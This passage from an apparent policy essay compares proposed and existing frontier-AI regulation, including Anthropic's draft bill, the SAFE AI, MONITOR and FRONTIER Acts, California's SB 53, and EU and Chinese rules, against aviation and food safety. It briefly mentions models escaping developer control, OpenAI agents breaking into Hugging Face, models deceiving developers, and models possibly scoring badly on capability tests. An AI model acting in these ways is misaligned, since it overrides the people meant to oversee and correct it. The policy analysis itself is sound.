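- loss of control over the model;
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

A government agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private bodies to do it. The government could block or reverse a release, with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei added that the most powerful systems might soon need stricter treatment, more like nuclear materials than aircraft.

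Anthropic then wrote a bill and showed it privately to members of Congress, as Politico revealed in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The power to block a model is much narrower than the comparison with the FAA suggests. The government could use it only if:

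- the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage;
- the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control;
- the Commerce Department asked a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the judge agreed.

This list omits automated research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay. The draft also reverses aviation's burden of proof. Boeing had to convince the FAA that the 787 was safe, but under the draft the government would have to convince a judge that a model was dangerous.

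Much of the government's evidence would come from outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This would prevent developers from paying more for a favorable result, but they could still look for a more lenient evaluator the next year.

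Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. CNA reports that the Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought weakening the shutdown power might make sense if one did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and liked its rules on auditors' access to information, but he considered it weaker than a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, partly because the draft let the regulator write almost no rules. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes Bullock, was much harsher. It accused Anthropic of fearing enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules against anyone, and objected that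 the draft would override important state laws.

Six weeks later, Amodei asked for considerably more. The outline he published on 30 November, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises, includes:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent tests, with government authority to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators inside each company, with "employee-like access";
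- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it develops more capable models.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and that companies that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm. The October draft proposed nearly the opposite on state powers.

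Amodei promised embedded evaluators in his September essay, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic now works with some. The company also plans to try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to impose. The company's wait is shorter, as one would expect from the example of the two competing firms. Anthropic has accepted a longer delay in training its next advanced model, postponing the start from November to January while it improves security and alignment.

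In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a body like FINRA, the industry-funded overseer of investment firms. A close copy would not depend on Congress for its budget and could offer salaries closer to what developers pay. It would also need compulsory membership, as FINRA has, because developers could otherwise leave whenever they disliked a decision.

OpenAI has backed the bipartisan version of the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, warns that outside testers cannot change how a company behaves without other tools to support them. The bills in Congress differ mainly in which tools they provide.

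### The bills in Congress

The newsletter Transformer considers two of the newest bills the strongest so far. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them with a third:

- the **SAFE AI Act**, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy;
- the **MONITOR Act**, from Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator;
- a revised **FRONTIER Act**, from Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House.

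All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The table compares them with Anthropic's draft, Amodei's outline and a plan from Representative Pramila Jayapal.

| Plan | Status | Who sets the standard | Who tests | What stops a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Mostly the developer | Developers and registered evaluators | A court order |
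| Amodei's November outline | Blog post | Federal law, as a minimum | Government agencies or licensed private bodies | A government order |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | An order from the Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | The new regulator | Independent verification organizations | Lack of approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New version of a July bill | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organizations | A government order |
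| Jayapal's charter plan | Outline | A new charter authority | Government testing facilities | Lack of approval, for high-risk systems |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating development. Government evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally and before its release. CAISI could limit the inputs used to build a developer's models or the speed at which they gain abilities, and could require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on abilities would first need an agreed way to measure them. A developer might also find ways to make its models score badly on the chosen tests.

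The act would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties, which would help a victim like Hugging Face. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also lists civil penalties for violations.

The act's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If the president signed the act in July 2027, they would start in January 2029. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 less than four months apart, so several generations of models could appear before then.

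Under the MONITOR Act, private auditors would test each advanced model, but it could not go on sale until the regulator approved it. Of the three bills, only this one would keep a model off the market if the regulator did not respond. Delay would therefore be a bigger problem than under the other two, and a shortage of auditors could hold up every release.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the most informative about how private auditors would work, though Trahan has since revised it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of checking for developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train:

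| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework | An assessment of whether its framework, governance and safeguards are good enough |

The melon farm's auditor did something like the first kind of check, and the farm passed because the checklist was poor. An assessment of the second kind could find flaws in the checklist itself. But the bill defines safety as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply that definition, an auditor would need an estimate of the chance of disaster, which nobody has.

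The bill would give auditors a better reason to be honest than most food auditors have. An auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would raise L, the loss from getting caught, in the formula for dishonest auditors. Auditors would also have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. However, the developer would hire the auditor for the yearly audit and could pay it, although neither could have a financial interest in the other.

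One clause lets the regulator raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Since developers keep learning to do more with less computing power, a dangerous model might eventually fall below the computing threshold, and only Congress could then bring it under the rules.

Attitudes to state law have changed quickly. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act that would have suspended some state AI laws for three years, according to the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the three leading bills included such a suspension. But Obernolte has not formally joined the FRONTIER Act, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

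Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is still a framework and not a bill, is modeled on bank charters. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. A new authority funded by charter fees would approve smaller companies. Executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The plan would also break up companies that own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and reserve board seats for a union and the public. It does not define an "AI company", so it is not yet clear how many firms it would cover. Requiring Congress to vote on each large company would also expose safety decisions to the lobbying that Stigler described.

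In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley also proposed compulsory testing, in a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers to submit models above 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy before release, with steep daily fines for those that refused. Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further and want to ban superintelligence permanently rather than license it.

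### Whether any of them can pass

Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats won majorities in that Congress of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Even with those majorities, the Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. President Trump, who opposes strict rules, could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have.

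Public opinion may help. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing "too fast". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a midterm exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Neither figure measures support for a regulator. The exit poll also combines AI with data centres, and a voter who objects to a noisy data centre nearby may have no opinion about model testing.

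Some Republicans have become slightly more open to AI regulation. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for much of this legislation, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. This is a modest demand, since a developer can already turn off a model that runs on its own computers. A kill switch is also useful only if somebody notices the danger and is willing to use it.

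### Blocking models without a law

On 2 June 2026, without waiting for Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing frontier models, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. CAISI, which would do much of the testing, has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to examine models before release, according to CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course increasing oversight of AI*.

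Ten days after Trump signed the order, export controls stopped Anthropic from freely offering two of its newest models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic halted access on 12 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed on 1 July.

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries, but they can also apply when a foreigner gets access to it inside the United States. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to block everyone from using a model, which may be why some accounts describe a bar on foreigners and others a complete suspension. A rule about foreigners is a clumsy way to make a model safe, because it does nothing about a dangerous American customer or an agent that escapes while its developer is testing it.

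In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord is voluntary, and AP describes its main measures as internal and external auditors who assess safety. The White House then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hashim and colleagues report that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

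Hashim and colleagues think that the MONITOR Act would "in effect" put the administration's current approach into law. That is fair about the government's power over releases, which is something like a veto. It is generous about the procedure, because developers have no rules they can follow to avoid that veto. An aircraft maker knows which rules its design must meet, agrees on the tests in advance and can challenge a refusal in court. In June, Anthropic had no published safety standard to meet, and American law largely exempts export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

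An informal veto can protect the public in an emergency. In June it took effect three days after a release, probably faster than officials could have acted under any of the proposed laws. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials used it because a model was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon does not prove that politics was behind the June decision, but the suspicion would have been easier to test if officials had published a standard and given written reasons.

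The deadline for hiring auditors is weaker than it sounds. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in food and in Gujarat. Qualified auditors are also scarce, and developers that must all hire one by the same date will have little time to find a good one. The accord is voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline. According to InfoCom, Amodei himself thinks that a single company backing out of voluntary promises could put the public at risk.

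### California, New York and Illinois

States have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
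- publish a report when they release a new frontier model;
- tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
- send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

The law also protects employees who report dangers. But it doesn't require anyone to approve a model, and the developer decides what its framework contains. The developer may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company in Anthropic's position could therefore drop a promise to pause without breaking the law.

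The definition of an incident leaves out many near misses. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would not qualify as loss of control. It might qualify under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" without requiring an injury. This difference in wording can determine whether a regulator hears about the kind of failures that proved most useful in aviation.

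New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported in December 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the act's text with that of California's law, and the final version is close to California's. New York requires faster reports than California, within 72 hours, and creates an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Unlike California, Illinois will require developers to have an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*.

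The fines are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. As the two-firm example suggests, such a fine would rarely outweigh the gain from beating a rival to market. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry a developer more, because a company that breaks its published framework gives its opponents written evidence.

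Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how strictly California applies its law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The three largest American developers are all based in California or do much of their work there, and a developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act grew out of EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. A toy maker usually checks its own product against official standards, keeps the evidence and puts a CE mark on the box. Authorities can then inspect the toy and take it off the market. The AI Act uses a similar method for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, though those duties do not apply yet.

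General-purpose models have separate rules, which took effect in August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can argue that the model is not especially dangerous despite its size. Otherwise it must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

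The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model itself or through independent experts, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. If the chance of that fine were one in ten, the expected penalty would be $60 million, compared with $100,000 under California's limit for a single violation. These powers are too new to have much of a record.

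A voluntary code sets out how developers can comply with the law. Developers that sign it promise to write a safety framework and give the Commission a report on each of their most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and find another way to show that it does.

China has come closest to requiring approval. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file the system with the internet regulator. In practice, officials test a chatbot and decide whether it may launch. The rules exempt systems that a company only develops or uses internally.

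The Chinese tests are mostly about content. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions on matters such as subversion, discrimination and commercial wrongdoing, and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, so a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That may be strict enough for censorship, but the test was not designed to find the rare, catastrophic failures that worry Amodei or Russell. China's example therefore shows that a government can make AI companies wait for permission, but it doesn't show that waiting prevents disasters.

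### Which plans resemble aviation, and which food

The MONITOR Act is closest to aviation regulation, because it would keep a model off the market until the regulator approved it. Private auditors would do much of the checking, as Boeing's employees do for the FAA, but they would not work for the developer. The Act still differs substantially from aviation regulation, because the FAA has an agreed scale of harm and knows from decades of experience which evidence to ask for. An AI regulator would have to develop both the scale and that knowledge after it had started to issue approvals. Amodei's June plan also aims for approval before sale, but under Anthropic's draft bill a model could go on sale unless a judge stopped it.

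Among the rules already in force, Europe's are the most like those for food. Developers must look for hazards, control them and keep records, and the authorities can inspect the evidence and order a recall. California's law resembles a food safety plan without an inspector, and Illinois will add an auditor. Both states let each developer set its own limits, whereas food rules impose some limits directly, such as required cooking temperatures.

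The SAFE AI Act borrows from both aviation and food regulation. Its safety standards and tests before use are similar to aviation's, but its evaluators would work inside the company, as inspectors do in a slaughterhouse. That suits a product that changes every few months and can do harm before anyone sells it. But the officials would work among the developer's engineers every day, and some would eventually be tempted to apply for a job there.

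Hassabis's body and Jayapal's charters are modeled on finance, where regulators mostly supervise firms instead of approving each product. The White House accord is closer to the food industry's private audits, which gave the peanut factory a top rating, than to how aviation or food is regulated today. But the factory also had a legal duty not to sell contaminated food, and the accord includes no comparable duty.
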